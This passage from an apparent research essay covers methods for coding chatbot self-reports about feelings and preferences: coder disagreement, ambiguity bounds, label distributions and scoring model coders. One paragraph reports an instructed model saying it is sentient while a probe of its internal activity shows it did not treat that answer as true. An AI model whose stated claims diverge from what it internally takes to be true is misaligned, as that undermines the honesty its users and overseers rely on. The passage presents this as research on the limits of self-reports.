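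However, hiding the speaker also removes information that helps coders work out what the words mean. "I'm running hot today" means one thing from a marathon runner and another from a computer. Similarly, "I feel drawn to the second option" may have a functional reading that occurs to people only when the speaker is a machine. If coders disagree about the sentence when it is attributed to a chatbot but not when it is attributed to a person, they may have opposed views about AI, or the sentence may really be ambiguous when a chatbot writes it. Rewriting the sentence so that it explicitly claims a felt experience can help to decide between these explanations. If coders still disagree, ambiguity is a poor explanation.

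Hiding the speaker's identity is also difficult in practice, because many self-reports contain phrases such as "as an AI", and removing them changes the text. The curiosity answer has no such phrase, so it would be easy to present without identifying the speaker.

### How sure each coder is

It might seem simpler to ask coders how confident they are. Dong and colleagues give a formula that separates uncertainty within each rater from differences between raters. If $x_k$ is the probability that coder $k$ would choose "affirms", $\bar{x}$ is the average for all $n$ coders and $s^2$ is the variance between them, then

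$$4\bar{x}(1-\bar{x}) = \frac{4}{n}\sum_{k} x_k(1-x_k) + 4s^2$$

The left side measures total disagreement on a scale from 0 to 1. If four coders each give "affirms" and "denies" a probability of 0.5, the total is 1, and all of it comes from uncertainty within coders. If two are certain of "affirms" and two are certain of "denies", the total is also 1, but all of it comes from the difference between coders.

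Coders who belong to two opposing camps should disagree confidently, so widespread indecision counts against there being two camps. But confident disagreement doesn't rule out ambiguity, because each coder may notice only one of an ambiguous answer's meanings and feel sure of it.

In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) measured individual uncertainty and group disagreement separately for ratings of online toxicity and word similarity. Adding context reduced uncertainty by 21% to 26% on the 10% of items where it was highest. Guidelines written after people had discussed their differences reduced disagreement by 11% to 22% on the most divisive 10%. Giving context for every item increased group disagreement by 2% to 4%. If each coder is unsure about a self-report, the researcher could therefore start by showing more of the conversation. If the coders are sure but disagree, it probably makes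 more sense to have them discuss their reasons.

### Unanimous coders can be wrong

Agreement can also mislead. Under the assumptions used earlier, with 200 ambiguous answers and 10% error on the rest, an answer that five coders all code the same way has only a 3% chance of being ambiguous. But this assumes that every ambiguous answer divides coders evenly. If half of the ambiguous answers have an obvious reading that 95% of coders adopt without noticing the other, the chance rises to about 15%.

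Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people fall back on such default readings when they have little context. When their raters saw only the words "boating" and "picnicking", most agreed that one neither implied nor excluded the other. After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, some raters thought boating there ruled out picnicking, while a smaller group still thought picnicking might or might not happen. Similarly, five coders who agree about a single sentence from a chatbot might disagree if they saw the conversation around it.

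Coders can also all misread a clear sentence. Suppose a researcher is studying whether chatbots ask people to respect their preferences, and one writes, "No preference of mine is too small to ignore." Most readers will probably read this as a request to respect even its smallest preferences. But "No mountain is too high to climb" means that people can climb every mountain, however high. By the same grammar, the chatbot's sentence means that people can ignore every one of its preferences, however small. The coders may have guessed the intended meaning correctly, but their agreement doesn't show that they noticed the literal one.

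*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) provides evidence of shared mistakes in ordinary annotation. It compared the majority judgments of human annotators with those of language models on whether conversations showed harmful intent. The two majorities differed in 91 cases, and the study traced the human errors to two recurring mistakes. More annotators with the same habits would probably have repeated them.

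Models can also agree too readily. In *How Do I ...?* (2026), 11 models classified students' questions to a chatbot with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.53, compared with 0.47 among human raters. Most of the models labelled one question "procedural", while the humans were split among "procedural", "concept" and "judgmental". Using models from different families may help. *The human-authorship halo* (2025), a study of bias in judging literary style, did this to reduce the chance that a shared bias would inflate agreement.

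Coders can all choose the correct code and still read an answer differently. Two coders might both code "I don't have feelings like yours" as "denies", one because they think the chatbot is denying all feelings and the other because the codebook applies that code to any denial of human feelings. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), several models and native speakers of eleven languages judged 179 records of a model's reasoning. The raters agreed about whether the final answer was correct, but not about whether the model had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it. A written reason for each code would reveal some of these differences.

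Asking whether a text looks ambiguous is not enough either. Dong and colleagues built a set of policies designed to mislead anyone judging by appearance, including some with decisive wording that raters would interpret differently. Their measure distinguished the policies that caused disagreement from those that didn't, but a language model asked to rate ambiguity directly failed to.

### Ambiguous words and the state behind them

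When a researcher has ruled out camps among the coders and shown that an answer has two readings, the evidence concerns the answer's wording. The state that the words describe may still be definite, so the two readings don't show that the AI system is in an in-between state, such as a borderline case of feeling.

Comșa and Shanahan give an example unrelated to consciousness. They set the sampling temperature of Google's Gemini to 0.5, a low value, and asked the model whether its temperature was high or low. It answered "relatively low" but called this just an estimate. At a temperature of 1.5, it said it did not directly have such a parameter. The temperature was an exact number both times, even though the model's answers were hesitant or confused.

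Training can create the same gap for reports about feelings. Kaiser and Enderby quote OpenAI's published rules for its models, under which the assistant should neither confidently affirm nor confidently deny that it is conscious. If pressed, it should acknowledge the debate without taking a definite position. A model that followed these rules would give noncommittal answers whether it had rich experiences, none or something in between. Many of those answers would clearly express uncertainty, but some, such as "I wouldn't claim to have feelings", can divide coders indefinitely. Heavy hedging like that of Mythos 5.1 is therefore weak evidence of an indeterminate state. However, rules don't always determine what models write. OpenAI's open-weight models denied being sentient quite firmly in Kaiser and Enderby's tests, although it isn't clear that the rules apply to them.

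Coders can also agree on an answer when the model's underlying state is ambiguous. A model could learn to write "Yes, I feel joy" every time someone asks, and every coder would correctly choose "affirms". If the model had a state that was a borderline case of joy, the answer would not reveal it.

The division of codes also doesn't measure whether the report is true, because the coders judged only what it claimed. If three of five coders read "I feel drawn to the second option" as a claim to have a feeling, that doesn't make it 60% likely that the chatbot has one, and the report could be false even if all five agreed.

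Kaiser and Enderby instructed Qwen3-32b, an open-weight model, to answer "Yes" to every question, and it answered "Yes" when asked whether it was sentient. They had also trained a classifier on the model's internal activity to detect which answer the model treated as true. Even under this instruction, the classifier's average probability for "Yes" stayed below 0.25. Coders would all correctly code the answers as "affirms", but the codes would be misleading about what the model seems to believe.

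The classifier doesn't settle whether the model is sentient either, because a model can be truthful and still be wrong about itself. Comșa and Shanahan count a report as introspective only if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. Coders can't check either condition from the text.

Kaiser and Enderby note that questions about sentience may even be badly formed. If so, "No, I am not conscious" might be neither true nor false, but "denies" would still be the correct code for it.

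## Analysing results without forcing one code per answer

Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot "Do you have preferences?" 100 times after a long conversation (condition A) and 100 times with nothing before the question (condition B). Five coders read all 200 answers and choose "affirms" or "denies" for each. They agree unanimously on 150 answers and split 3–2 on the other 50:

| | All five "affirms" | All five "denies" | 3–2 for "affirms" | 3–2 for "denies" |
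|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition A | 20 | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Condition B | 30 | 60 | 0 | 10 |

Suppose also that the researcher has ruled out slips, missing rules and camps among the coders, and concluded that all 50 contested answers are ambiguous. Whether the chatbot affirms preferences more often in A or in B now depends on how the researcher treats those 50:

| Treatment | Condition A | Condition B | Which affirms more? |
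|---|---|---|---|
| Majority code | 45% | 30% | A, by 15 points |
| Averaged label distributions | 41% | 34% | A, by 7 points |
| Separate "ambiguous" code | 20% affirm, 40% deny, 40% ambiguous | 30% affirm, 60% deny, 10% ambiguous | B, by 10 points, among clear answers |
| Bounds | 20–60% | 30–40% | Could be either |

Some researchers exclude contested answers. Here that would leave 20 affirmations among 60 answers in A and 30 among 90 in B, a third in each. However, a standard significance test on the majority codes gives a p-value of about 0.03, so a researcher who looked only at the top row could easily publish A's lead as a finding.

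### What each treatment assumes

Of the 45 majority affirmations in A, 25 would become denials if one coder changed sides, but a reader who sees only "45%" can't know that. Taking the majority vote also means assuming that every answer has one correct code, and we have supposed that the contested answers don't.

Averaging the label distributions counts a 3–2 split for "affirms" as 0.6 of an affirmation and a 3–2 split for "denies" as 0.4. For condition A this gives

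$$\frac{20 \times 1 + 25 \times 0.6 + 15 \times 0.4}{100} = 0.41$$

This is the chance that a randomly chosen coder from the panel would code a randomly chosen answer from A as "affirms". It's a good measure of how readers take the chatbot's answers, but it's harder to interpret as a measure of what the chatbot claims, since 41 clear affirmations and 59 clear denials would also average 41%. Nakamura and colleagues object that when several codes are defensible, averaging them creates a new quantity that depends on how much weight each reading gets. In this example, the weights depend on who happened to be on the panel.

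Those weights can vary a lot even among careful coders. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, had nine people label 6,731 Arabic YouTube comments as sexist or not sexist, with three native speakers for each of three dialects. All nine correctly labelled at least 95% of the hidden control comments, which had clear answers. Yet one Moroccan annotator labelled 33% of the comments sexist and another labelled 55%. Replacing one with a copy of the other would move the three-person average by about seven points, as much as the gap between A and B in the example. Comparisons are safer if the same people code both conditions, but only the individual codes show how far the coders' thresholds differ.

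The separate "ambiguous" code shows that B has both more clear affirmations and more clear denials, which the other treatments obscure. The long conversation may have made the chatbot's answers vaguer without making it more inclined to claim preferences. But this treatment discards the direction of each split, and the researcher has to decide whether a 4–1 split also counts as ambiguous.

Analysts can report bounds instead of choosing one reading of each ambiguous answer. The lower bound counts none of the ambiguous answers as affirmations, and the upper bound counts all of them. The bounds don't show which reading more coders favoured, and their accuracy depends on how well analysts judge which answers are ambiguous.

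### Who decides that an answer is ambiguous

In the example, the researcher inferred ambiguity from splits and follow-up checks. If the coders had instead been given "ambiguous" as a code, the results might have been very different. In the lighthouse answer, the chatbot says it doesn't have preferences "the way you do" and then picks a story. If all five coders notice that this supports both codes but have to choose one, they may well split 3–2. Given the option, all five would choose "ambiguous". But if three coders notice only the preference and two notice only the denial, they will split 3–2 whether or not "ambiguous" is an option.

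Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compare two ways of collecting human ratings of AI output. In forced choice, a rater picks one option, while in a response set, a rater marks every option that seems reasonable. They prove that, even if raters never make mistakes, forced choices reveal what the raters found reasonable only if there is an option for every possible response set. A yes-or-no question meets this condition if it has a "maybe" option and raters must use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

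The missing information can change which model coder looks best. Guerdan and colleagues tested five models on online comments that people had rated for toxicity by forced choice. Nobody knew how many raters who chose "not toxic or hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic", so they tried several assumptions. Assuming none would have, Claude Sonnet 3.5 matched the decisions implied by the human ratings on 61% of comments and Mistral Small on 6%. Assuming 40% would have, the figures were 42% and 100%. These models are old, but testing newer ones would leave the same gap in the human data.

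An "ambiguous" code has its own problems. A tired coder may use it to avoid a hard decision, and a coder who is sure of one reading won't use it even if another reading is also plausible. Coders may also use it for answers that clearly express doubt, which belong under "uncertain".

Researchers should probably ask coders for a first choice and then for any other code the wording supports, along with the words that support it. They can then distinguish five coders who each saw two readings from five who each saw only one. The extra codes also help when there are more than two categories. "I don't know that I feel anything" can mean "denies" or "uncertain" but not "affirms", so it should widen the bounds for the first two codes but not for "affirms".

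### Calculating the bounds

Nakamura and colleagues developed their bounds for political texts, after finding that language models and people tend to disagree about the same ones. Let $\hat{y}_i$ be 1 if answer $i$ has the code "affirms" and 0 otherwise, and let $a_i$ be 1 if the answer is ambiguous and 0 if it is clear. For $N$ answers, the share of affirmations lies between a lower bound $L$ and an upper bound $U$:

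$$L = \frac{\sum_i \hat{y}_i(1-a_i)}{N}, \qquad U = L + \frac{\sum_i a_i}{N}$$

The distance between the bounds is simply the share of ambiguous answers. Both formulas assume that the clear answers have the right codes.

Few researchers can check thousands of answers for ambiguity by hand. Nakamura and colleagues therefore have several models code everything and treat disagreement among the models as a provisional sign of ambiguity, $\hat{a}_i$. People then review a random sample of the answers, and the researcher replaces $a_i$ in both formulas with

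$$\tilde{a}_i = \hat{a}_i + \frac{s_i}{\pi}\left(a_i - \hat{a}_i\right)$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if a person reviewed the answer and 0 otherwise, and $\pi$ is the probability of review. If people review one answer in five, each correction counts five times, because it stands for similar mistakes among the answers that nobody reviewed.

Suppose models code 1,000 self-reports. Their majority code is "affirms" for 300, and they disagree enough to flag 100 as ambiguous, including 60 of the 300. Without any human review, the bounds would be 24% and 34%. People then review 200 answers chosen at random. They find that five flagged answers are clear, three of them coded "affirms", and that 18 unflagged answers are ambiguous, eight of them coded "affirms". The estimated number of ambiguous answers is

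$$100 + 5 \times (18 - 5) = 165$$

and the estimated number of ambiguous answers coded "affirms" is 60 + 5 × (8 − 3), or 85. That leaves 215 clear affirmations, so the corrected bounds are 21.5% and 38%. The models had missed many of the ambiguous answers, and the uncorrected bounds were too narrow.

Reviewers' mistakes also affect the bounds. If reviewers call a clear answer ambiguous, the bounds become wider than necessary, but if they miss an ambiguous answer, the bounds may exclude a defensible result. Nakamura and colleagues therefore recommend treating a text as ambiguous whenever a reviewer can't rule out a second defensible code. In an extended version of the method, reviewers also correct the models' coding errors on clear texts.

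### When the bounds are too wide

In the two-condition example, A's share of affirmations could be anywhere from 20 points below B's to 30 points above it. The bounds show that one condition has more affirmations only if its clear affirmations outnumber the other condition's clear affirmations and ambiguous answers combined. B has ten more clear affirmations than A, but it would need a lead of more than 40 because A has 40 ambiguous answers.

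The extremes of that range are rather artificial. A falls 20 points below B only if a reader counts every ambiguous answer in A as a denial and every one in B as an affirmation, which is hard to defend if the answers use the same wording. If all 50 say something like "I don't have preferences the way you do", a consistent reader would count either all of them as affirmations, which puts A 20 points ahead, or none of them, which puts A 10 points behind. Grouping ambiguous answers by wording can therefore narrow the range, though in this case it is still unclear which condition scores higher.

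The researcher can also work out when A would lead. If the same share $r$ of the ambiguous answers in each condition are affirmations, A has $20 + 40r$ and B has $30 + 10r$, so A leads whenever $r$ is more than a third. Readers can then decide whether a share that high is plausible.

Even a fairly small share of ambiguous texts can undermine a result. Nakamura and colleagues applied their bounds to a study of which countries describe climate change as a security threat at the United Nations. They reviewed 200 of the 4,525 passages and found 24 (12%) ambiguous. The study used a regression, in which some passages raise a coefficient and others lower it, so the bounds are calculated by giving the ambiguous passages the labels that produce the highest and lowest possible coefficients. Defensible labels for these passages could reverse the sign of the estimated coefficient. Two methods that gave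 every passage a single label produced much more precise estimates, but only because they ignored the ambiguity.

If a chatbot gives the curiosity answer in nearly every run, the bounds will stretch from near 0% to near 100%. This shows that the question rarely gets a codable answer, and the researcher should probably ask a different one. The bounds also leave out sampling error, so they need confidence intervals, which will widen the range further.

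### Scoring a model coder against a distribution

Researchers who keep the label distributions can test whether a model coder predicts how human coders split. If five people split 3–2 for "affirms", a model coder that assigns "affirms" counts as correct against the majority label, whether or not it predicts the split.

NLP researchers have held three competitions called Learning with Disagreements on this problem. The second, described in *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), covered only subjective tasks such as detecting offensive language. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third, which covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and natural language inference. Teams could predict the distribution of labels for each item, the label each annotator chose, or both.

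For categories with no natural order, the organisers measured the error in a predicted distribution by its Manhattan distance from the real one. If $p_k$ is the share of people who chose code $k$ and $q_k$ is the predicted share, the distance for one answer is

$$D = \sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

This distance is 0 for a perfect prediction and 2 for a completely wrong one. If coders split 3–2 for "affirms", a prediction of 100% "affirms" has a distance of 0.8. For ratings on a scale, the organisers used a measure that penalises distant guesses more than near misses. They had dropped an earlier measure, cross-entropy, because it can behave counterintuitively.

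Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, propose soft accuracy, a score that is easier to interpret. It adds up the smaller of $p_k$ and $q_k$ for each code. When each coder picks one code, soft accuracy equals $1 - D/2$ and can be read as the share of the distribution that the model got right. They warn that a popular alternative based on Jensen–Shannon divergence can be misleadingly high. If people split 50–50 and a model predicts 20–80, soft accuracy is 0.7 but the alternative is above 0.9.

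In the competition's irony task, the best system had a distance of 0.422 (79% soft accuracy), compared with 0.518 (74%) for a baseline that predicted the same distribution for every item. Predicting individual annotators was also hard, with error rates of 29% for the best system and 32% for the baseline. Results were much better on the VariErr data, where the best system cut the error rate for individual annotators from 34.5% to 12.4%. The leading teams on that data gave their systems the annotators' written explanations, which is some evidence that reasons are worth collecting, although an explanation can also reveal the label. Every annotator in the tests had also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well the systems would predict a new coder.

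Average distances can be misleading. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) points out that a model that predicts close to 50–50 for everything will score well on contested items. In condition A, such a model would have a distance of 0.2 on each of the 40 contested answers and 1 on each of the 60 clear ones, for an average of 0.68. A model that gave the majority code with complete confidence would average 0.32, even though it never predicted a split. Researchers should therefore report scores for clear and contested answers separately.

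Bazaid and Zubiaga trained two Arabic language models on majority labels, on label distributions or on each annotator's labels. All three methods predicted the majority label about equally well. Training on distributions usually brought predictions closer to the annotators' labels on contested comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones. None of the models reliably identified contested comments. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best score for ranking them was 0.67, while a simple method based on word counts scored 0.60. GPT-5.6 Terra scored between 0.54 and 0.62 when prompted to estimate how many of the three annotators would call a comment sexist.

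A researcher therefore shouldn't ask one model to guess how people would split on a self-report and publish the guess as a label distribution. Disagreement between several models has helped to locate contested political texts, but researchers should also check it against human coders.

### From pilot to publication

The following procedure would give a researcher the data for all four treatments.

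1. **Pilot the codebook.** Several coders code a small random sample of answers separately, giving a reason for each code and listing any other code that the wording supports.
2. **Revise the rules.** Where the reasons rely on a rule that the codebook doesn't contain, the researcher writes one and tries it on new answers. Nakamura and colleagues suggest continuing until clearer instructions no longer resolve the disagreements.
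3. **Recode everything.** The same coders apply the final codebook to all the answers, including those from the pilot, without knowing which condition each answer came from. Some control items and repeated answers go into the mix.
4. **Review what stays contested.** Fresh coders read the contested answers, along with a random sample of the rest, and record every defensible code. Plain rewrites and changes of speaker can help to separate ambiguous wording from opposed beliefs about AI.
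5. **Publish the individual codes.** The data should include each answer, each coder's code under a consistent anonymous label, the reasons, the results of the review and every version of the codebook.

Revising the coding rules can clarify a comparison more than any statistical method can. Suppose the 50 contested answers in the example came from a pilot, and a new rule settles 32 of the 40 in A, 22 as "affirms" and 10 as "denies", but none of the 10 in B. The bounds become 42–50% for A and 30–40% for B. Under the new rule, A has more affirmations than B however anyone reads the remaining answers. The researcher should publish the rule with the result, because someone who defines "preference" differently may not accept it.

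### Cost and small panels

This is a lot of work, since five coders and 200 answers make 1,000 codes before any review. It takes less work to have several models code everything and people review only a random sample, as in the method for estimating bounds. Researchers can also put more effort into the codes that matter most. For example, in a study about affirmations, there is little reason to spend hours on answers that could only be "denies" or "uncertain".

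Small panels are a more serious problem. If three out of five coders say "affirms", the 95% confidence interval for the share of all similar coders who would say so runs from about 15% to 95%. Five codes therefore give a very imprecise estimate of the label distribution for a single answer, though an average over 100 answers is steadier. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, note that three to five ratings per item is usual. They cite their earlier work, in which 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough to compare models reliably, provided more than ten people rated each item. By that standard, 100 answers with ten or more coders each might be a better use of the budget than 200 with five. But those studies tested which of two models came closer to human ratings. To estimate how often a chatbot affirms preferences,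 a researcher also needs enough answers to capture how much the chatbot varies.

Coding more answers doesn't average out the habits of a small panel, because the same few people code all of them. Pandita and colleagues demonstrated the effect with 350 conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. They simulated a comparison between two models using 5,000 ratings. The p-value rose from 0.019 to 0.045 when they accounted for each person having rated many conversations. Researchers can make this correction only if they know which codes came from the same coder, and many public datasets leave that out.

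### Choosing the convenient treatment

A researcher could pick whichever of the four treatments gives the most attractive result. In the example, someone who hopes to show that long conversations encourage claims of preferences would choose the majority code, and a sceptic would count only the clear answers. Always using majority vote at least removes that choice.

A researcher who uses only majority vote still has to choose how to break ties and whether to drop contested answers. A better safeguard is to name the main treatment before anyone sees the results by condition, then report the others beside it. The people who review contested answers shouldn't know the condition or the current totals, since a few decisions about what counts as ambiguous could move a bound far enough to change the conclusion. If the treatments lead to different conclusions, researchers should report this in the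 paper's summary as well as in an appendix. Publishing the individual codes lets sceptical readers repeat the analysis with their own treatment.

### When one code is enough

Many studies won't need any of this in their main results. Suppose that, out of 100 answers per condition, A had 70 clear affirmations, B had 20, and each had five ambiguous answers. The bounds would be 70–75% for A and 20–25% for B. A would be far ahead however the ambiguous answers were handled, so the researcher could report majority codes and state how many answers were contested.

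A single code also makes sense when a rule settles what the study is measuring. A researcher studying how often chatbots use the phrase "I prefer" might count any answer containing an unqualified "I prefer" as an affirmation. Coders who follow the rule will agree, and second readings of some answers won't affect the count. The researcher should then describe the result as the frequency of a phrase, not as the share of answers in which the chatbot claims to have preferences, because the rule doesn't determine which answers make that claim.
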